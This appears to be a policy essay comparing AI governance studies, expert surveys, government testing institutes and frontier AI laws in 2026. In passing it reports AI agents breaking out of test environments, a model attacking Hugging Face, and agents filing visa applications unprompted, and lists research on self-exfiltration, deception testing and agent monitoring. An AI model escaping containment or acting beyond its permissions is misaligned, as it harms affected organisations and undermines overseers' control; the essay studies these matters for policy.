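The IAPS study shows roughly this pattern. Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of the nine visions, while a larger US lead over China looks less valuable under visions aimed at preserving an international balance of power. Theft of a model would damage both a slowdown and a single leading project, and with many developers it could give criminals a model whose safeguards they can remove. Theft also affects all three risks that Delaney and colleagues consider, because the thief might be a hostile state, a group trying to seize power, or someone careless about alignment.

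A lead is different because the US can't gain one without China falling behind. Someone who favours a single leading project would welcome that, but a strategist who relies on a balance of power would see it as a threat. In the sabotage scenario in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Barnett and Scher's report, countries don't want others to gain a strategic advantage, so a growing lead could provoke an attack.

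The two objectives are harder to separate than this suggests, because better security at American companies widens the US lead if China has been catching up partly by stealing American secrets. Security is still easier to accept because China can protect its own developers too. But a strategy that depends on the threat of sabotage requires each state to find and disrupt the other's projects, and very strong security would make that harder. This may be one reason support for cybersecurity is not quite universal.

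### What their agreement is worth

CFG's closest match to developer cybersecurity is its proposal for high-security data centres to handle Europe's most sensitive AI work. CFG wants these to meet the equivalent of SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale, and rates them essential in Arms Race and Takeoff, important in Big AI, valuable in Diplomacy and useful in Plateau. So both studies favour protecting model weights, even though CFG wants to make Europe less dependent and IAPS wants to reduce three global risks. Their agreement is more informative because these aims differ, so neither aim can fully explain it.

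But the two studies are far from independent. Just in its argument for secure data centres, CFG cites two reports, *Secure, Governable Chips* and *Verification for International AI Governance*, that IAPS lists among its own research. If the two studies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula above they are worth about 1.3 independent studies. They also recommend different things. A government could build an excellent secure data centre for its intelligence services while frontier companies remained easy to steal from.

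Even so, this agreement on protecting model weights is more useful than many broader ones, because a government could fund the protection this year and a critic could check whether it worked. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two broader prerequisites for benefiting from AI: an ecosystem where people keep meaningful agency alongside AI systems, and a global security architecture stable enough for people to build that ecosystem. Supporters of all three test plans could accept both and still disagree about what to do next.

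## What surveys of strategists and experts found

CFG's scores came from seven colleagues, and the IAPS ratings also reflect the views of a small team. A survey can reach many more people and show which goals they share even when they disagree about the overall plan.

### A survey of 53 goals

In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent its survey to 229 people it thought knew about AI governance from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to humanity's long-run future, and 107 (47%) responded. Respondents described their theory of victory and suggested goals that were missing from the list. They also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

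Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of the 53 goals. Their answers are closer to advice for a grantmaker than to judgments of importance, which makes sense because Open Philanthropy commissioned the project. Someone might think a goal is vital but not want to fund it because governments already spend plenty on it, or because a foundation's money would make it look partisan.

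Rethink Priorities put the results in a shared folder rather than in its announcement, and at first readers had to request access. It later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because it had changed its mind about the risks and benefits, but it still expects readers to follow a policy on sharing information from the report. The ratings therefore can't be quoted freely alongside those from public surveys. This is a pity, because the main public surveys since then cover narrower subjects, such as company practices or research topics.

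The survey also predates ChatGPT and other events that one of its authors later said had "majorly changed the landscape" and opened new opportunities for policy. The author still considered it a good overview for people who already knew the basics, but warned that it might now seem to have odd omissions.

### Broad agreement on what companies should do

In spring 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, asked experts what companies trying to build AGI should do to reduce risk. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports that 51 of the 92 people invited from AI companies, universities and civil society responded. The respondents rated 50 practices on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

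The average score was 1.39, and a majority agreed with every practice but one. Five practices scored at least 1.76:

- assessing a model's risks before release
- testing it for dangerous capabilities
- having a third party audit it
- restricting how people can use it
- red teaming, in which outsiders try to make the model do harm.

Four of the five lowest-scoring practices involve telling or showing outsiders something before release. Notifying other AI companies scored 0.4, and letting their researchers examine the model scored 0.7. Notifying the people a model would harm and notifying the government each scored 0.9. So these experts strongly supported outside auditors hired by the company but were less keen on informing its rivals or the state, although all four scores were positive.

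In their full paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), the GovAI researchers suspect that abstract wording increased agreement. For example, nobody disagreed that companies should establish "appropriate safety restrictions" for powerful models, but hardly anyone would favour inappropriate ones. The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement, which is too little time to consider how a company would carry out each practice or what it would have to give up.

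Staff at AI companies agreed more (1.54 on average) than people in civil society (1.36) or academics (1.16). However, GovAI chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so the company staff in the sample may have been much keener on safety measures than the executives who decide on them. Their agreement may therefore be weak evidence that the companies would welcome the practices.

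The following year, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts a more demanding question. For 27 measures, they asked whether each would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Agreement was again high:

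| Measure | Agreement across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audit before release | 62–87% |

The experts also chose their preferred combinations of up to ten measures. Each of these three appeared in more than 40% of the combinations, a threshold only slightly above the 37% expected if everyone had picked ten of the 27 measures at random. A measure can therefore have the support of most experts without being a priority for most of them.

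### From agreement to action

Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well, and competent regulators oversaw it. This keeps the question manageable but leaves out much of the difficulty of AI governance.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed European policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and a few people from industry in mid-2024. Of the 203 people invited, 29 responded over two rounds. They broadly agreed that whether European AI regulation lasts will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its technical details or scope.

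Ojanen and colleagues used a Policy Delphi to ask experts separately how desirable and how likely various policies were, such as new citizen panels on AI in the EU. An ordinary Delphi survey questions a panel of experts several times, reporting the results back to them between rounds, and usually aims for consensus. A Policy Delphi is meant to bring out the range of opinions and the assumptions behind them. The policies that experts most wanted, including more citizen participation, tended to be ones they thought less likely and less feasible, a gap that an agreement scale alone would not have shown.

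*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners. The team included two staff members of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions. A majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would personally accept. They agreed that the government lacked an independent capacity to test AI systems, but disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. According to the report's foreword, the community has largely reached the right verdict, but this hasn't been enough to make the institutions act.

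These answers probably understate current concern. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the survey closed before any of the recent cybersecurity incidents in which people lost control of frontier models.

### Ranking research and security priorities

If nearly every proposal gets approval, a funder needs to know which ones matter most and what they would cost. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to find out for technical research on AI reliability and security. They listed 105 research areas and asked experts to rate the ones they knew from 1 to 5 on two statements:

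- Importance: solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion of damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Each area's "promise" score is the product of its two averages, with a maximum of 25. Forecasting which new capabilities appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Tests for CBRN capabilities came second at 20.22, followed by tests for deception and related behaviour at 20.19 and monitoring of AI agents at 19.70.

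The exact order isn't reliable. Only 53 of the 515 people invited responded, and only three of them rated the top area's importance. If a fourth had rated its importance at 3, the average would have fallen to 4.50 and the promise score to 19.13, putting the area in joint fourth place. Detecting hidden capabilities scored lower, at 18.59, but that result is more reliable because 16 people rated the area on each statement.

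The recruitment method may also have raised the scores. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area, and encouraged everyone to stick to areas they knew. This avoids uninformed answers, but many people may have been rating the importance of their own work, so it isn't very informative that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

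Protecting model weights did much better on importance than on tractability:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 |

The promise scores came from a question about $10 million over two years, so the low score for secure weights doesn't show that they are a poor goal. O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated security programmes that cost more and last two to five years, which a government could afford even if a small foundation couldn't.

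A later exercise by RAND and the AI security company Irregular found a similar pattern. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked 14 people at a workshop to rate the importance of 68 possible projects. Seven other experts estimated the effort each would take, and researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. Cost-effectiveness was then

average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

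A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first for importance, and an online hub for security guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Only two items made the top ten on both lists: systems for sharing information about threats and incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. Two ways of protecting model weights, confidential computing and a tamper-proof hardware module, ranked fourth and eighth for importance, but neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

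Unlike the other surveys, this one tried to measure how much more one project matters than another. The researchers converted importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given the experts. Suppose ten people all rate a project 4. Its converted score is 10. If five people rate another project 5 and five rate it 3, the ordinary average is still 4, but the converted score is

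(5 × 100 + 5 × 1) / 10 = 50.5.

The divisive project now looks about five times as important as the one everybody likes. This may be right, since a few projects could matter far more than the rest, but it gives a lot of influence to anyone who gives 5s freely. The number of existing efforts also has a large effect, because the first one halves a project's cost-effectiveness.

Some of the authors stood to gain from the results. Irregular, whose researchers helped design the workshop, sells security assessments and red teaming, and specifications for top-tier red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured the authors' interests. Outside experts supplied the importance and effort scores, which also reduces the risk of bias.

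### What a high rating means

It is tempting to line up these surveys and count the proposals that keep doing well. Third-party audits, for instance, did well with both GovAI's experts and those of Uuk and colleagues. But the surveys asked different questions, and each left something out:

| Survey | A high rating means | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Funders should support the goal | Whether it is important or just short of money |
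| Schuett and colleagues | Companies should do this | How much good it would do |
| Uuk and colleagues | It would reduce a risk if done well | Whether anyone will do it well |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Solving the problem matters, and $10 million would help | What a much larger programme could achieve |
| Gekker and colleagues | It matters a great deal for AI security | How AI security compares with other goals |
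| Ojanen and colleagues | The policy is desirable, or likely | What else would have to give way |

Most of the ratings measure agreement within a group that the organisers chose. If organisers invite people who broadly share their outlook and give them essays arguing for a particular priority, the results may largely reflect the organisers' own opinion. A larger sample of the same kind of people wouldn't fix this.

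Measuring support for each item separately also gives little indication of which items should take priority over others. A company could agree with all 50 of GovAI's practices and still have to decide which ones its security team should work on this month. Asking people to rank the options could help, but experts can find ranking hard. Some respondents to the Policy Delphi said they considered many of the options equally important, so Ojanen and colleagues dropped ranking questions from the second round.

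Averages also hide disagreement about whether a goal does good or harm. On GovAI's scale, a practice scores 0 if every expert is indifferent, but also if half strongly support it and half strongly oppose it. A strategist can mostly ignore the first practice but should investigate the second, because its opponents may have spotted a way it does harm. Experts in GovAI's survey disagreed most about whether companies should avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing ones, a practice that 16.2% opposed. Some opponents might have thought it would slow useful progress, and others that it would help less careful companies catch up.

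None of the public surveys asked how a goal would do in each of three scenarios: an agreed slowdown, a single leading project, and many developers. The Rethink Priorities survey comes closest in design, because its respondents both described their theory of victory and rated the goals. In principle, an analyst could use their answers to check whether people with different theories of victory wanted to fund the same goals.

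### Polling or reasoning

A more basic objection is that a survey is the wrong way to find good goals. On this view, strategists should work backward from an outcome such as surviving the arrival of powerful AI, research the available options, and let others criticize their reasoning. The hope is to discover goals and obstacles that nobody has thought of, whereas a survey mostly collects opinions about items already on its list. If few respondents have thought hard about a goal, averaging their hunches won't make up for the lack of an argument.

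This is a good objection to treating a survey as the final ranking. Rethink Priorities itself later commissioned a review closer to the alternative, *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, in which Dickens reviewed 34 areas and identified 77 organisations while looking for neglected opportunities. Such a review depends heavily on one person's judgement, but readers can at least follow his reasons and say where they think he went wrong.

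But surveys can help people reason. Rethink Priorities wanted to broaden the range of options people could easily consider and to guide further work on assessing them. One reader new to the field valued the list of goals because it showed how much there was to work on. Surveys can also add options. GovAI's respondents suggested another 50 practices, all but two of them from a single person. Nobody else had a chance to rate these, so we don't know whether experts agree on them, but a strategist could examine each one.

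People who all work backward from a single leading project may also never meet anyone who thinks that widening one country's lead would ruin the chance of a treaty. Surveying people with different theories of victory would reveal that disagreement with fairly little effort. The strategist could then ask both groups what evidence would change their minds, which is more useful than knowing that their average rating was slightly above zero.

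## Technical expertise inside government

Government expertise has done well in most of the exercises so far. CFG considered it useful in all five of its futures, and the national security practitioners in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey agreed that the US government lacked an independent capacity to test AI systems. Some of this popularity may come from vagueness, because "capacity" can mean at least four things:

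- awareness: officials know roughly what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing
- testing: government staff can examine a model themselves, ideally before its release
- judgement: officials can tell good outside advice from bad
- authority: someone who learns of a problem can make a developer fix it.

A government can have some of these without the others. Between May and August 2026, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, according to a New York Times story cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Nobody in government would look for this without being aware that agents might do it. Testing could show whether the agents would do it again after the company's fix, and judgement would help officials decide whether to believe the company's explanation. On authority, Jay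 Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. A call from a senior official may well be enough when a company wants to cooperate.

### Advice without in-house knowledge

CFG argues that hiring consultants and professors to provide awareness doesn't work well for governments, because officials who know little about AI struggle to ask the right questions or to choose between advisers who disagree.

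CFG gives a cautionary example from the Netherlands, where the government asked its Scientific Council for Government Policy, an official advisory body, to analyze AI and public values. The council took three and a half years to write *Mission AI*, a 500-page report. According to CFG, the report never mentions large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and came out three weeks before ChatGPT. The timing is probably off by a year, since the Dutch original seems to date from November 2021 and ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

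An extra year makes the timing less embarrassing. But if CFG is right about the contents, the omission is still serious, because in 2020 OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a large language model that could already write passable articles.

The case supports hiring experts less than it first appears to. The council is part of the Dutch state, so the government already employed scholars. It may have lacked people who followed frontier research closely and could have pointed out the gap in an early draft. Even they might have missed it, since many AI researchers underestimated language models in 2021. The three and a half years are harder to excuse, because no amount of expertise would have kept a report current for that long.

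### Does each plan need it?

The argument for in-house expertise has four premises:

1. The government will face decisions that turn on technical facts about AI.
2. Outsiders won't supply those facts reliably and in time.
3. Government staff could establish them.
4. The people in charge would act on what the staff found.

The first premise looks safe under all three test plans, although the decisions differ:

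| Plan | A decision the government would face | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed slowdown | Whether to lift the limits | Whether safety research has made enough progress |
| Single leading project | Whether to hand safety research over to AI systems | Whether those systems can be trusted with it |
| Many developers | Whether to object to a release | Whether the model's safeguards hold |

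The second premise is strongest when there are many developers. Companies know their own models best, but they also have a financial stake in how those models are assessed. In 2026, OpenAI and other developers often took weeks or months to disclose that agents had broken out of their test environments, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found the cases, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Under a slowdown, each state has a similar reason to play down its own progress. The premise is weaker for a single project, which would employ many of the best experts anyway. But those experts would be working for the project's success, and a president would still need someone outside it who could recognise that it was going wrong.

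The third premise is partly true, because some facts are much easier to test than others. The fourth is the weakest. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey suggests that national security specialists already agree on much about AI risk but haven't gotten institutions to act. More experts inside government wouldn't necessarily change this.

This affects what a strategist should ask for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four premises have chances of 90%, 80%, 70% and 30%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is

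0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 15%.

Better testers might raise the third figure from 70% to 90%, which would bring the total to about 19%. If a clearer route from test results to decisions instead raised the fourth figure from 30% to 50%, the total would be about 25%. A government that has decent testers but no way to use their results should work on that route before improving its testers.

### What in-house testers can establish

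Cyber capabilities show both the value and the limits of government testing. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling US agencies to set up a classified process for measuring these capabilities in AI models. As Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains, developers can volunteer a model for evaluation. If it scores above a threshold, they give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

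Testers set up a simulated network, give the model a goal and count how often it succeeds. They may ask the developer to turn off the safeguards, since someone who stole the weights could do the same. Results vary from run to run, so testers repeat each task many times.

A single success is informative, because it proves that the model can do the task whatever its developer claims. Failures are less so. If a model's true success rate is *p*, it fails all of *n* independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that testers can't rule out with 95% confidence is therefore

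p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 20 failures in a row, this is about 14%. After 100, it is still about 3%, which isn't very reassuring if an attacker can make a thousand attempts and needs only one to work. The calculation also covers only the tools and instructions the testers used, so someone with better ones might succeed.

Testers can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe. Evidence of danger is useful in a world of many developers, because it is a reason to delay a release. But a slowdown eventually requires evidence of safety, because someone has to decide that it is safe to continue. The third premise then depends on progress in safety research as well as on hiring.

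Developers can run similar tests, but a public institute can run the same test on several companies' models. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the US centre has examined unreleased models and works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. These companies would not normally see each other's unreleased work. Government testers may also know from classified sources what real attackers are trying to do, and they don't lose revenue when a model fails a test.

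### The UK, the US and the EU in late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been the most successful recruiter, attracting former OpenAI and DeepMind staff within months. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, mostly had to settle for more junior people. CFG blames bureaucracy and limits on salaries. It wants governments to offer close to industry pay and skip the usual months-long recruitment procedures. Even then, a security clearance can take 6 to 18 months, by which time developers may have replaced the model the new recruit was hired to test.

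The American centre's budget for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that this is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which puts AISI's at roughly $80 million. The Institute for Progress has proposed $84 million and 184 staff, or about $460,000 per person if both figures belong to the same plan. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 22 people.

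The day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, told a House committee that the centre needed more money to attract people who could easily earn more in industry. He suggested "tours of duty", in which specialists join the government temporarily. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know what it would require.

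The centre has also lost two directors. Collin Burns left in April 2026, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post story cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its research and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

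The EU has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act lets the Commission demand information and access from developers of general-purpose models, order changes and impose fines. The British and American bodies depend on developers' consent.

| | UK AISI | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Senior people from leading developers | Hard to compete with industry pay | Mostly more junior people |
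| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can be compulsory |
| Power over a release | None of its own | None of its own | Can require changes or restrict a model |

The EU's powers are less effective than they seem if junior officials have to judge whether a large company's safety evidence is sound. AISI has the expertise but lacks these powers, so a developer that disliked its questions could stop cooperating.

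In the US, authority lies mostly outside the centre. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the centre's parent institute is only consulted. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order also rules out using its provisions to create compulsory licensing. Yet the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic that same month, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. The government can evidently act against a developer whether or not it has a test result.

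### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, a few days after leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

Clayton chairs the force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes their careers in law, business and investment, with no AI research. This needn't matter much if they have good staff. Kupor could even help, since his office is responsible for the federal workforce.

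At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted a charter and asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts the 120 days from the adoption of the charter, which would make the force's own recommendations due around 12 February 2027. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, and Michael began work on a reporting system. Two days later, Clayton said that mandatory reporting was under consideration.

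By 12 November, officials were urging agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so that companies would be less afraid to report them. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg, describes this as a shift from threatening penalties to offering incentives. It could be a sensible trade, because the government learns nothing from incidents that companies hide, but the government also gives up some of its power to punish companies.

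In early December, the force met the companies that had signed the accord. They agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

So far, the force has plenty of access to the president and seems to borrow most of its expertise. This resembles the Dutch arrangement, except that the timescale is 120 days rather than three and a half years. Someone inside government still has to judge whether the science advisers' report is right, and CAISSI is the obvious candidate.

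### Capture, independence and the will to act

The people who know frontier AI best have mostly worked for frontier developers. They may share their former employers' assumptions, own stock in those companies or hope to return. Tours of duty make this worse because recruits will soon need another job. CFG recommends conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods, but a recruit's knowledge goes out of date during a long cooling-off period. Someone barred from testing a former employer's models would still test its competitors' models, which is also a conflict. The simplest remedies are probably to make recruits sell their stock and to have a second team, with different backgrounds, replicate important results.

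Excluding everyone with a company background would be worse. If the rule under which Burns apparently lost his job applied generally, the US centre would lose many of the best candidates. Excluding them also wouldn't prevent capture, since companies can influence policy without placing anyone in a testing team. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft of the June order in late May 2026, after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. An institute with its own evidence is one of the few ways to counter that sort of pressure.

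Political control is a separate danger. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. In the story, which ABC News carried, critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more prominence and money.

Both could happen, which makes the goal harder to specify. A senior official can also use the direct line that Fist and colleagues recommended to give the institute instructions. One way to get the benefit with less of the risk is to have the institute report to the White House, while a law fixes its budget and requires it to publish its methods and unclassified results on a schedule. Obernolte's bill would give the centre a legal basis, but a hostile administration could still leave the director's post empty.

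In his 2021 exchange with a policy practitioner, Muehlhauser mentioned sceptics who doubted that smarter government would help enough to be decisive. Others fear that a government that understands AI will race harder, which could make expertise harmful on balance. The practitioner answered that being smart isn't enough by itself, and that a government ideally also has good incentives and space to act. The practitioner often planned with COM-B, a model in which behaviour depends on capability, opportunity and motivation. Awareness, testing and judgement are forms of capability, and authority is a form of opportunity. A government could have all four and still do nothing, because none of them provides motivation.

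The events of 2026 support the practitioner's view. The US government had a testing centre throughout, but it created the task force only after a series of AI-caused security breaches had alarmed the public. Leaders seem to have been motivated by the incidents rather than by the expertise they already had. This is also the best argument for hiring experts early, because leaders can become motivated within weeks of an incident and may lose that motivation almost as fast, while a single security clearance can take over a year. Expertise may therefore be decisive mainly in the short periods when leaders want to act and don't know what to do.

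### Signs that the goal has been reached

Budgets and staff numbers only measure what goes into an institute. An outsider would do better to look for things that are hard to do without real capacity:

- The government discovers a serious incident before the developer or a journalist reports it.
- A developer delays or changes a release because of a government test, and says so.
- The institute publishes a finding that is awkward for a large company or for its own minister.
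- It keeps its experienced staff, and keeps publishing, through a change of director or government.
- Officials reject a piece of outside advice and give technical reasons.

The US centre currently lacks the fourth sign, since it no longer publishes. A government that tests in secret could do well on the others without outsiders knowing, so missing signs are weaker evidence than visible ones. The science advisers' report will give the US a chance to show the last sign. If the task force publicly corrects a technical mistake in the report or asks for missing evidence, someone inside government can probably read such a report critically. If it adopts every recommendation without comment, outsiders will learn very little.

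## Government access to information about frontier AI development

Government testers can only examine models they are given access to. Under the June 2026 order, the US government gets a volunteered model at most 30 days before other trusted partners do. By then the company's own staff may have been using it for months, perhaps to help build its successor. A test shortly before release therefore comes late for addressing the risk that a model will misbehave inside the company or speed up AI research there. A model that the company never releases may get no outside test.

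Governments and companies have five main ways to get this information out:

| Instrument | What it reveals | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | How the developer plans to manage catastrophic risks | Everyone | Before anything goes wrong |
| Mandatory incident report | One event that meets a legal definition | A government agency | Hours or days after discovery |
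| Whistleblower protection | Whatever worries an employee enough to report it | A regulator or senior colleague | Whenever someone dares |
| Independent audit | Whether the developer follows its own framework | The auditor in full, others with redactions | Usually once a year |
| Embedded evaluator | How the company trains and uses its models day to day | The evaluator, and others if the contract allows | Continuously |

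Frameworks and incident reports contain only what the company has noticed and written down. The other three can reveal things that its managers missed or would rather not mention.

### What the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same thresholds and much of the same wording. New York amended its act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital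 Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
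| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages from January 2027 |

All three laws require developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, but they define deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't require a report. Instead, large developers must send a state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This requirement comes closer than any other in these laws to what officials most need, but it is fairly weak. In California, a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by itself, while in New York the regulator has to agree. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that companies consider whether to negotiate for less frequent summaries.

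The public sees even less, because the laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. California will pass incident reports to legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) notes that these copies may also omit anything companies call a trade secret. After almost a year of mandatory reporting, the public still has no official count of incidents, because the state's first annual report, with anonymised totals, is not due until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

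California's whistleblower rules are also narrow, covering only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and protecting only what they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. But in court, once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. SB 315 has no such provision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois goes beyond California by requiring an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, but SB 53 already requires one.

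The Illinois law adds an audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may require that this be done on its premises and without taking notes. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the state is also entitled only to a redacted copy, so a private auditor may know more about a frontier developer than the officials who enforce the law.

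California passed two further laws in 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations from 1 January, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Neither law requires developers to hire verifiers or auditors, but the two might help produce the auditors that Illinois will need.

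The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The strictest duties are presumed to apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and include reporting serious incidents "without undue delay". The most useful difference is probably that the Commission can ask developers its own questions, whereas the state laws mostly list the documents that developers must write. It is less clear how far the Commission's powers extend to models that a company uses only in its own offices in California.

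President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and their red-teaming results. According to the Institute for Law & AI, officials had mostly used the relevant section of the act for one-off surveys of defence industries, so a continuing duty to report was unusual. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He has since told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that New York's and California's laws could be prime targets.

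### Evaluators inside the company

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and a company could probably meet its wording on auditors by hiring a firm that visits once a year and reads policies.

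Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than this. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, and OpenAI soon followed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that, according to Anthropic, the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training and talk to staff.

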